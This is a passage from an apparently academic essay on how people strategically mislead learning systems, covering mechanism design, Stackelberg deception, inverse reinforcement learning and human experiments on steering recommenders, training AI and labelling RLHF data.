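Charging people for their opinions may be harder than calculating the right charge. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect it as a tax, or that a technology company could deduct it from labellers' pay. But labellers who take the job to earn money might prefer to work elsewhere. Hao and Duan point out that settling payments with mobile users for every question is expensive. The learner also has to solve one planning problem with everyone included, and then another for each person who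 might owe something, with that person left out. In a large group choosing between a few options, though, most people don't change the result and so pay nothing.

VCG also counts only the preferences of the people who take part, and the labellers who train a chatbot are a tiny share of its users. A labeller who pushes the chatbot towards answers that millions of users dislike pays nothing unless other labellers dislike those answers too.

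## Can the learner allow for strategic behaviour instead of removing it?

The thermostat's designer could keep the averaging rule and correct for the housemates' exaggeration. In the equilibrium described earlier, Ana and Ben each type 16 when they want 18 and 24 when they want 22. A thermostat programmed with this pattern can treat a 16 as an 18 and a 24 as a 22, then set the room to the average of the temperatures they want.

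But Ana may find out about the correction. Suppose the thermostat halves every number's distance from 20. If Ana wants 18, she now does best to type 12, which the thermostat reads as 16. Once Ben adjusts too, the room ends up at the same temperature as before the correction. So a correction works only if people still do best by behaving as it assumes when the learner applies it.

To use this idea in IRL, the learner needs a model of how people act when they know it is watching. Let σ(a|s, θ) be the probability that a demonstrator with reward weights θ then takes action a in state s. If the learner's belief about θ was b(θ), Bayes' rule gives its new belief after it sees the action:

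b′(θ) = σ(a|s, θ) b(θ) / Σ_θ′ σ(a|s, θ′) b(θ′)

Ordinary IRL can use the same formula, but with a σ that describes someone who acts as if nobody were watching.

### A thief and a guard

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies the extreme case, in which the learner is watching its opponent. An attacker knows his own reward function, but the defender, who is the learner, does not, and she loses whatever he gains. The main application is computer security, where an intruder might want to steal payment details or shut down a factory. Both sides act at once, then see each other's actions and the new state, but the defender never sees the rewards.

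In their small example, a thief and a guard each choose twice between a museum and a gallery. A visit is worth θ to the thief at the museum and 1 − θ at the gallery, or half as much if the guard is there. Suppose θ is 2/3. If the guard relies on old records of a thief who preferred the gallery, the guard waits there both times, and the thief collects 2/3 at the museum twice, for a total of 4/3. If the guard instead tosses a coin for the first visit, the thief goes to the museum and gets 1/2 on average. The guard concludes that the thief prefers the museum and waits there, so the second visit is worth 1/3 and the thief's total is 5/6.

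Zhang and colleagues present these moves as equilibrium strategies, but the thief can do better if both visits count equally. If he starts with the gallery, he gets only 1/4 on average, but the guard then waits at the gallery while the thief takes 2/3 from the museum, for a total of 11/12.

Suppose the guard knows that he might do this, and that θ is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. In equilibrium, both types of thief toss a coin to choose their first building, and the guard then returns to the building where she saw him with probability 7/8. This makes the thief indifferent between the two buildings, because starting at the wrong one loses him 1/4 on the first visit and gains him 1/4 on the second.

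| Thief's first visit | Guard's second visit | Thief's average total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| His favourite | Where she saw him | 5/6 |
| The other building | Where she saw him | 11/12 |
| Coin toss | Where she saw him, with probability 7/8 | 7/8 |
| His favourite | Coin toss | 1 |

The guard learns nothing from the first visit in this equilibrium. Both types go to the museum with probability 1/2, so σ cancels out of Bayes' rule and her belief stays at 50–50. Observing the same behaviour on more nights wouldn't change her belief. She still does better than a guard who ignores the first visit, because the thief spends half of his first visits at the building he likes less.

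Bayes' rule also requires the guard to know the thief's strategy, which she can't observe. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with a second game, called the dual game, in which the guard keeps one number for each reward function the thief might have and updates these numbers using only his actions and the state. Her equilibrium strategy in the dual game is also an equilibrium strategy in the original game, so she can defend herself well without working out what he wants.

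They tested an approximate version on randomly generated computer networks with 6 to 10 nodes, 20 of each size, with ten possible intents. The attacker earned less than against a defender who had inferred an intent from past attacks, but that inference was generally wrong and the defender never revised it. The experiment is good evidence that it helps to keep learning during an attack. It is weaker evidence that it helps to allow for deception, because it did not include a defender who kept learning but took every action at face value.

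The dual game also depends on the two sides having opposite interests, which lets the defender plan for the worst case. A learner meant to serve its demonstrators has to find out what they want.

### What the learner has to know

A learner can sometimes allow for strategic behaviour, as first-price auctions show. In these auctions, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so everyone bids less than the item is worth to them. Suppose two bidders' values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids half their value, so the learner can infer a value of 0.6 from a bid of 0.3. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list first-price auctions among the games in which equilibrium behaviour identifies people's rewards under mild assumptions.

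This inference requires knowing what the bidder believes. If she expects two rivals instead of one, she bids two thirds of her value, so a bid of 0.3 means the item is worth only 0.45 to her. For demonstrations, the learner also has to know the demonstration weight β. A driver who makes a small detour may care a lot about both the learner's later routes and her own trip, or she may care little about either.

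The learner must also know which equilibrium people are playing. In the game of chicken, two drivers approach a junction and each either swerves or goes straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1, and the other loses 1. If both go straight, each loses 10. The game has one equilibrium in which only the first driver swerves and another in which only the second does, so the same rewards can produce opposite behaviour.

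Fu and colleagues applied their method to the equilibrium in which the first driver swerves. The method assumes that each driver's reward doesn't depend on what the other does, so it inferred that the first driver always prefers to swerve. This fits what she did, but wrongly predicts that she would also swerve for a driver who always gives way. Fu and colleagues note that infinitely many games are compatible with a single equilibrium, and that much earlier work assumes the game has only one equilibrium. Watching the same driver with different opponents would help tell these games apart.

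The types also have to behave differently. The two thieves act alike, so knowledge of beliefs or equilibria would not help the guard.

### Hiding from a learner that comes back

Even in auctions, the inference can fail if the seller uses it. If bidders expect her to work out what each of them would pay and set a higher minimum price next time, they will bid less now. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole analysed it in 1985 for a planner who revises a firm's incentives after seeing what it produces.

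Suppose a warehouse offers a monthly bonus of $20 for packing faster than the target. The extra effort costs a worker $10 if she finds the job easy and $30 if she finds it hard. In a single month, a worker who finds it easy would earn the bonus and show that she can pack faster. But if the warehouse would then make her faster pace the target for the other 11 months, with no bonus, she would gain $10 once and lose $10 eleven times. So she packs slowly, just like a worker who finds the job hard.

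The warehouse could learn her type by promising to leave the target unchanged. But once she has revealed her type, the warehouse would profit from breaking the promise, so she needs a reason to believe the warehouse will keep it.

In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) study this kind of concealment when the learner can commit to a strategy. In a Stackelberg game, a leader announces a strategy and a follower responds to it. Their example has a ranger who can patrol one of two areas and a poacher who chooses one to attack. If the chosen area is unguarded, a type-A poacher gains 3 from area 1 or 1/3 from area 2, while a type-B poacher gains 1 from either. Both types lose 1 if the ranger catches them.

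If the ranger knew the poacher's type, she would guard area 1 three quarters of the time against type A, so that he gains an average of 0 whichever area he attacks. Against type B, she would divide her time equally. If she tries to learn the type from how the poacher responds to trial patrols, type A can respond as type B would. She then divides her time equally, and he attacks area 1 for an average gain of 1. Type B has no reason to pretend, so both types respond as type B and she can't tell them apart.

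The ranger can stop the imitation by guarding area 1 very slightly more than half the time against an apparent type B, so that a real type B prefers area 2. To keep up the pretence, a type A must now attack area 2 like a real type B. He loses 1/3 on average there, so he does better to behave honestly and get 0. If the two types are equally likely, the ranger's average payoff is 0.2475, compared with 0 if she ignores the deception and 0.25 if nobody deceived her.

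This works because the poacher has to act like the type he imitates throughout the pretence, much as a demonstrator has to take a detour to mislead. But Gan and colleagues prove that when there are many types, even finding an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable if the leader requires honesty and can randomise over her plans for each type.

The follower's problem is easier. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan et al., 2020) shows that a follower who can imitate any payoffs can compute the best ones to imitate in polynomial time. In one of the paper's examples, he raises his payoff from 0.01 to 1, while the leader's falls from 0.99 to 0. The only limit is that he can't push her below the payoff she could guarantee herself whatever he did.

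Deception can help both sides, though. Gan and colleagues give a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a follower pretends to like mutual cooperation. The leader then commits to cooperate, and both lose 1 instead of 2. As with teaching, a learner that prevented this deception would make both sides worse off.

### Slowing the learner down

A person has less reason to mislead a learner that takes a long time to react. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider an agent who values each round γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. If the learner waits D rounds before it uses any of her actions, and each round is worth at most 1 to her, everything she can influence is worth at most γ^D/(1 − γ) today. To keep this below ε, it is enough to wait

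D = T_γ log(T_γ/ε) rounds, where T_γ = 1/(1 − γ)

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that means 922 rounds. She would then give up at most 0.01 in any round to mislead the learner.

An agent can act quite differently from her best response and lose almost no payoff. A poacher who is nearly indifferent between two areas can attack either, and the ranger's payoff may depend heavily on which he picks. The learner therefore needs an algorithm that tolerates such deviations, and Haghtalab and colleagues develop one for each of four kinds of game.

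Delay also slows learning. The simplest way to add delay is to rotate among D copies of an algorithm, which can multiply the regret by D. For pricing, Haghtalab and colleagues instead collect responses in batches, and regret over T rounds grows as √T + T_γ, ignoring logarithms. If the agent doesn't discount the future, T_γ is infinite and no delay is long enough. This agrees with the result that a perfectly patient buyer can defeat every pricing algorithm.

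When a single demonstration is followed by deployment, delaying deployment by D rounds multiplies its value relative to the demonstration by γ^D, and so multiplies β by 1/γ^D. At γ = 0.99, a delay of about 690 rounds would raise β from 0.001 to 1, but people would have to wait that long for a useful system.

Differential privacy, which the lottery over retraining programmes relied on, limits how much each person can influence the outcome, rather than when she can influence it. In 2007, Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar proposed it as a way to achieve approximate honesty. If one person can change any outcome's probability by at most a factor of exp(ε), and utilities run from 0 to 1, she can gain at most exp(ε) − 1 by lying, or about 0.01 for ε = 0.01. This holds whatever she believes about the others, and the learner doesn't need to model her strategy.

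The guarantee weakens for groups, because each additional member adds ε to the exponent. Ten people who coordinate can gain at most about 0.105 each, but for a hundred people the bound exceeds 1, so it rules out nothing. The same happens if one person contributes a hundred times, unless the designer sets ε to cover all her contributions together.

*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) combines delay with incentives that the learner works out during the interaction. In its model, a principal deals repeatedly with an agent who has a new private type in each round. The principal asks for the type and recommends an action, but she sees only her own reward. She doesn't know either side's reward function or how much the agent discounts the future.

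Their algorithm first delays its responses so that the agent has little reason to plan ahead. It then offers choices that reveal which rewards each type prefers, narrowing down the possibilities much like a binary search. Finally, it tries out promising plans, leaving a margin for error in its estimates so that the agent still wants to follow the plans. The principal's regret grows only as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

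That result is impressive given how little the principal sees, but she aims to maximise her own reward. The algorithm represents each type's reward as a direction without a length, because the length doesn't affect what the agent chooses. A learner that adds up several people's rewards needs the lengths too, so it would still have the problem of comparing one person's interests with another's.

### Choosing what to watch

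A learner can also get more information by changing the situations in which it watches people. Suppose a ranger always divides her time equally between two areas. One poacher gains 3 from area 1 if it is unguarded and loses 1 if she catches him there, while another gains 2 and loses nothing. Both average 1 from area 1, so if they value area 2 equally, they behave the same way no matter how long she watches. If she guards area 1 three quarters of the time, the first averages 0 there and the second 0.5, so they may respond differently.

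*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* shows that a fixed strategy can cause this problem even with unlimited data. In some games, no fixed strategy lets the leader learn enough to be confident of playing well later. The paper's algorithm therefore changes the leader's strategy from round to round. After a warm-up phase, it repeatedly picks the strategy for which the follower's response should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the follower's reward.

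With d features and K observations after the warm-up, the leader's expected loss from acting on the inferred reward shrinks in proportion to √(d/K), ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. But the warm-up can be very long, because its length includes a factor of exp(2ηS), where η measures how closely the follower maximises his reward and S limits the size of his reward weights. If ηS is 5, this factor is about 22,000.

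In 50 runs of a simulated anti-poaching task, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative, even though some of them had the advantage of observing equilibrium play and it did not. The paper's experiments support probing people with varied strategies, but its followers don't try to hide anything. Each gives a noisy best response to the current strategy and ignores how the leader will use that response. A poacher who knew the ranger was testing him could imitate someone else in every test.

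Delay might solve this by giving the poacher little reason to look ahead. But his remaining errors would be deliberate. The algorithm treats errors as random, so its guarantee wouldn't automatically apply.

### Correcting for strategies or removing the need for them

When people can send any message without penalty, the revelation principle implies that modelling their strategies can't achieve anything in equilibrium that a mechanism with honest reporting couldn't. But the two approaches require different knowledge. Under the median rule, a neighbour needs to know only how much water she wants, and the designer doesn't need to know what she believes about the others. Correcting for exaggeration requires knowing how much each person exaggerates. If Ana honestly types 18, the thermostat that halves distances from 20 interprets it as 19, an error the uncorrected thermostat would have avoided.

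In exchange, a learner that knows people's beliefs may have more rules to choose from. Gibbard's theorem restricts rules that give everyone a dominant strategy, but it doesn't apply when people's best strategies depend on what they expect others to do.

Modelling strategic behaviour can also do better than removing it when behaviour has consequences, because the revelation principle can then fail. Gan and colleagues construct games in which the leader gets nothing from any policy that makes every follower honest, but does better when some followers imitate another type. Honest followers in these games always respond in ways worthless to the leader. A follower who imitates the other type has to respond as that type would, which is what the leader wants. Similarly, Beth's rule for buying produce works only because Pam disguises her decent crates.

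The revelation principle also assumes that the designer can commit to a rule. The warehouse can't do this if it raises its target as soon as it learns that a worker is fast, and a developer that keeps retraining a system on new behaviour may be unable to commit either. If so, the developer has to work with partly concealed preferences, whether it models them or not.

Inferring preferences from strategic behaviour is more reliable when people acted under a rule the learner knows and didn't expect anyone to use the data later. Bids from old first-price auctions are an example. A new way of interpreting those bids can't change them, although it may change how people bid in future auctions.

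## Do real people behave as these models assume?

The theorems so far assume that people notice a learner is watching, work out their best response to it, and have a fixed reward function. Experiments support the first assumption better than the other two.

### Steering a music player

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people online to try it, and analysed data from 657 of them. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip songs. The player chose songs at random, so only the instructions differed between groups. Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half thought the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, one group also read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes,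 another read that it would give more weight to listening time, and a third read nothing about how it worked.

Participants who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs on average, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and spent nearly a fifth less time on each song. Their behavior also depended on what they were told about the algorithm. Participants who thought it tracked likes and dislikes used them on 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it tracked listening time.

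Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who read about listening time gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than people who read nothing, although their instructions never mentioned likes. But information about the algorithm should matter more to people who expect recommendations from it, and the experiment produced no strong evidence that it did. The effect of expecting recommendations is more convincing because each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose. This effect was also larger among regular users of music services, who presumably had more to gain. They gave 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for occasional users.

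These participants were mostly teaching. They gave up some listening to supply more data, much as the teachers in Ho and colleagues' experiments changed their behavior to be understood. But teaching can involve false statements. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up in the hope of hearing similar bands. A learner that took this at face value would correctly infer that they liked the genre but wrongly infer that they liked the song. Another participant described clicking "like" on things they disliked on YouTube, and "dislike" on things they liked, so that the site couldn't pigeonhole them.

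About 47% of participants said they steered algorithms in everyday life. That figure is unreliable, because ChatGPT classified the answers and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across ten separate sessions.

There is less evidence about people trying to change what others see, which is closer to the problem of a shared policy. In a survey of 100 users in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Some wanted to help creators grow. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites research on TikTok users who followed accounts and shared videos partly to resist the suppression of marginalised groups. So some people try to influence shared outcomes, although a survey of 100 can't show how common this is or whether it works.

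### Giving up money to train a machine

Pressing a like button takes almost no effort, but *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) uses a task in which steering the learner costs money. The task uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal.

In the experiment, 217 people each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. About half knew their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less) than the control group did, and treated fair offers much the same.

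Participants sacrificed little, because their bonus was 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting $3 therefore lowered the expected bonus by about 0.6 cents. The result shows that people will give up some money to influence a learner, but not how much they would be willing to give up.

Since the later session promised a 15% bonus, participants could have been trying to get better offers for themselves. But in a second experiment, some participants trained an AI that only other people would meet, and they also rejected more unfair offers. This is a problem for the collegial approach, because someone who cared only about her own earnings would have no reason to mislead a learner that would never affect those earnings, whatever her demonstration weight. A designer therefore can't secure honesty just by keeping demonstrators away from the deployed system, and would have to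 treat their concern for strangers as part of their reward.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. Accepting a low offer would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them, but they still rejected unfair offers. The researchers conclude that people rely on intuition when they train AI. Participants may also care about fairness, in which case rejection could be a best reply under a reward function that includes it.

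In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from their university, WashU. Participants who had trained an AI later played again, knowing that their choices would no longer train anything, but they kept behaving as they had during training. This finding is harder to fit into the model. If training changes people's habits, a designer can't observe honest demonstrations afterwards just by switching the learner off.

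### Was Tay a victim of strategy or mischief?

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of people misdirecting a learner. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks, and Microsoft shut it down within about 16 hours, blaming a coordinated attack by a small group of users.

The pranksters would have had little reason to send Tay the same messages if it couldn't learn from them, so in a broad sense they were strategic. But they probably weren't exaggerating their preferences, since nothing suggests that they wanted a chatbot less offensive than the one they asked for. If they wanted the worst behaviour they could get, they could have asked for it honestly under a strategyproof rule. Some of Tay's worst tweets also required no learning, because users had told it to repeat their words.

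Tay is therefore mainly a case of mischief, and weak evidence for the kind of manipulation that mechanism design can prevent. But it does illustrate a practical weakness in the theory. Fickinger and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with inputs that are extreme in content rather than in number, and their model gives each person one demonstration. On Twitter, one person could send hundreds of messages from several accounts, and even a median offers little protection if a few people can supply most of the data.

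### How good are people's best replies?

The largest test of how people respond to a learned rule took place in Kenya. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, gave 1,557 people an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app offered some of them up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if it predicted from their phone use that they had a high income. Others could earn money if it predicted that they were intelligent.

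The researchers paid randomly chosen people to change particular habits, such as making more calls, and used their responses to estimate how hard each habit was to fake. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier to change than calls. The researchers then built a rule that relied less on habits that people could easily fake. When participants could see how the rule worked, accuracy fell by an average of 23% with standard methods and by about 8% with the new rule.

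A designer could in principle measure the cost of misleading demonstrations in the same way, instead of guessing β. But Björkegren and colleagues could check the app's guesses against people's actual incomes, while a designer inferring people's rewards has no such record of their true rewards.

In Kenya, people who saw the rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by very different amounts, according to *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021). People with only vague information often moved in the wrong direction. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found in *AI assessment changes human behavior* that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI assesses them, because they believe that AI values analytical qualities. They were responding to their idea of the rule, which may have been wrong.

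Manipulation can still do harm when people make such errors. The neighbour who wants 4 minutes of watering gains from any roughly correct guess about the others. The errors cause more trouble for a learner that tries to undo exaggeration, because it has to know how far each person has exaggerated. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* makes a related criticism of classifiers designed to account for gaming, arguing that stable solutions in the standard model depend on everyone being perfectly strategic.

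### Honesty when honesty is best

People also make mistakes when they have nothing to gain by lying. The clearest evidence comes from programmes that match applicants to schools or hospitals by deferred acceptance. Each applicant ranks the places she wants, and a computer sends her application to her first choice. Each institution provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who move on to their next choice. An applicant who arrives after a rejection competes on the same terms as one who ranked the institution first, so she loses nothing by starting with a long shot, and ranking honestly is a dominant strategy.

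Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek (2018) tested this on 1,714 medical students in the United States who had just gone through the national residency match, which uses a version of this procedure and matters a great deal to their careers. In a similar matching task for money, 23% of the students misrepresented their preferences.

Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez (2006) had earlier studied school choice in the laboratory. They set how much money each participant would earn for getting into each school, so they knew each participant's honest ranking. Under deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof, 72% of participants ranked honestly in one setting and 56% in another. Under a rule that rewards clever ranking, fewer than a third did. Strategyproofness increased honesty, but many participants still ranked schools dishonestly.

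A field study by Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found errors that are hard to explain as unusual tastes. Applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel could rank the same place with and without a scholarship as separate options. Of the applicants the researchers could check, about a fifth ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out, although the money came with no conditions. Weaker applicants did this more often, perhaps because they expected to be turned down for the scholarship.

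The mistake made no difference to where applicants studied if they were right about their chances. Georgy Artemov, Yeon-Koo Che and Yinghua He found that most such mistakes in Australian university applications were harmless in this way. This is somewhat reassuring for people who run a match, but less so for someone designing a learner that will use the inferred preferences elsewhere. For example, a learner that took the Israeli rankings literally would infer that many applicants preferred not to receive money.

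How much these errors matter depends on the rule for combining reports. Suppose 200 of 1,000 neighbours misreport how much water they want. Even if all 200 ask for far too much, the median rises only to a watering time that 62.5% of the other 800 would consider at least enough, whereas the average has no such limit.

### Making the best choice obvious

Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017). A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a person might first depart from it, the worst result she could get by keeping to it is at least as good as the best she could get by departing. She then doesn't have to work through what the others might do. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if everyone has an obviously dominant strategy.

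Suppose the robot waters the lawn for the shortest time that any neighbour writes down. Honesty is a dominant strategy, but not an obvious one, because a neighbour who wants 4 minutes could write 4 and get 0 if someone else writes 0, or write 3 and get 3. Now suppose the robot waters until anyone says stop. Before 4 minutes have passed, stopping the robot certainly gives her too little water, while waiting brings her closer to 4. If everyone is honest, the robot waters for the same time in both versions, but only the second lets her see at each moment that honesty is best.

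Li compared two such versions of one rule in the laboratory. People in groups of four received money prizes in a random order of priority. When they submitted rankings in advance and a computer chose for them, 36% of games ended differently than they would have if everyone had ranked honestly. When they picked in turn from the prizes that were left, only 7% did.

The stricter standard leaves fewer rules to choose from. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski showed in 2018 that no obviously strategyproof mechanism can always produce the same matching as deferred acceptance. Stopping the robot at the first call lets whoever wants the least water decide for everyone. With ideals of 2, 4 and 9 minutes, total discomfort is 53, compared with 29 under the median rule. Stopping at the second call would give the median, but it would not be obviously strategyproof. A neighbour who wants 4 minutes and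 honestly calls first at 4 might have to wait until 9, while calling at 3 would get her exactly 4 if someone else called at 4.

Li's standard is probably too strict in some cases. Few people would be confused by a majority vote between two routes, yet it fails the standard because an honest vote can lose and a dishonest one can win.

Two of the methods for demonstrations do meet it. One is random dictatorship, if the learner draws one person first, tells her that it will copy her, and only then watches her demonstrate. The other is Fickinger and colleagues' collegial mechanism for tasks with one step. When β is above their bound, a misleading demonstration loses the demonstrator more than she could gain from the learner's response, so the worst result of honesty is better than the best result of misleading the learner. She still has to understand how much her own trip matters compared with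 the learner's, but she doesn't have to predict anyone else's behaviour.

### Is there a preference to report?

People can report a preference honestly only if they have one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF labels often don't reflect a stable preference. They compared ratings that the same person gave to nearly identical material in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. The ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

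Some of the differences are extreme. One person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 large differences between ratings of identical material in PRISM. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 cases, as with the greetings, and had constructed one on the spot in 14. Since they chose these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. The PluriHarms comparison had 100 raters but only seven pairs of prompts.

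In PluriHarms, people who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. This is evidence against the usual defence of RLHF, that errors average out over many labels. Leaving out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be arithmetical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The changed verdicts aren't necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves the reward models trained on the labels.

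Filtering out inconsistent labellers may also create a new reason to exaggerate. A labeller who always gives the most extreme answer that favours her side will look perfectly consistent, while an honest one who wavers may not, so strategic labellers are more likely to remain.

People may also label carelessly. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) models chatbot users who choose between two responses but have little reason to choose carefully. An attentive user picks the better response with the same probability as the general population, and a completely inattentive one chooses at random. The developer estimates each user's attentiveness by showing them pairs of responses, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and discards labels from users who rarely favour the stronger model's response.

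This method can confuse unusual tastes with carelessness. Someone who likes the weaker model's style will choose it about as often as someone who isn't paying attention. Carelessness also distorts the inferred strength of a preference. If an attentive user picks one of two options 70% of the time, a user with the same preference who chooses at random half the time picks it 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model would infer that the second user's preference is less than half as strong.

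If a person has no fixed reward function, the honesty condition has no true reward function to compare her report with. A strategyproof rule can stop her from gaining by a false answer, but the wording of the question can still determine her answer. Whoever writes the questions may then influence the result more than any labeller does. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people have stable preferences in many simpler comparisons, and that a weak preference can still be useful. Their evidence comes from ratings, so it doesn't show whether everyday behaviour, such as a driver's regular choice of route, is more stable.

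### Tests with human demonstrators

No published experiment appears to have tested an incentive-compatible IRL method with human demonstrators. Fickinger and colleagues and Landolt and colleagues used only simulated people. Björkegren and colleagues tested a rule designed to withstand gaming on real people, but it predicted personal characteristics rather than rewards. Treiman and colleagues observed real demonstrations but didn't try to make honesty the demonstrators' best choice.

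Chen and Sönmez's method would suit such a test. Researchers could assign each participant a sum of money for every route on a map, then pay her for both the route she demonstrates and the one the learner chooses. By varying the ratio of the two payments, they could see whether participants stop misleading the learner at the demonstration weight the theory predicts.
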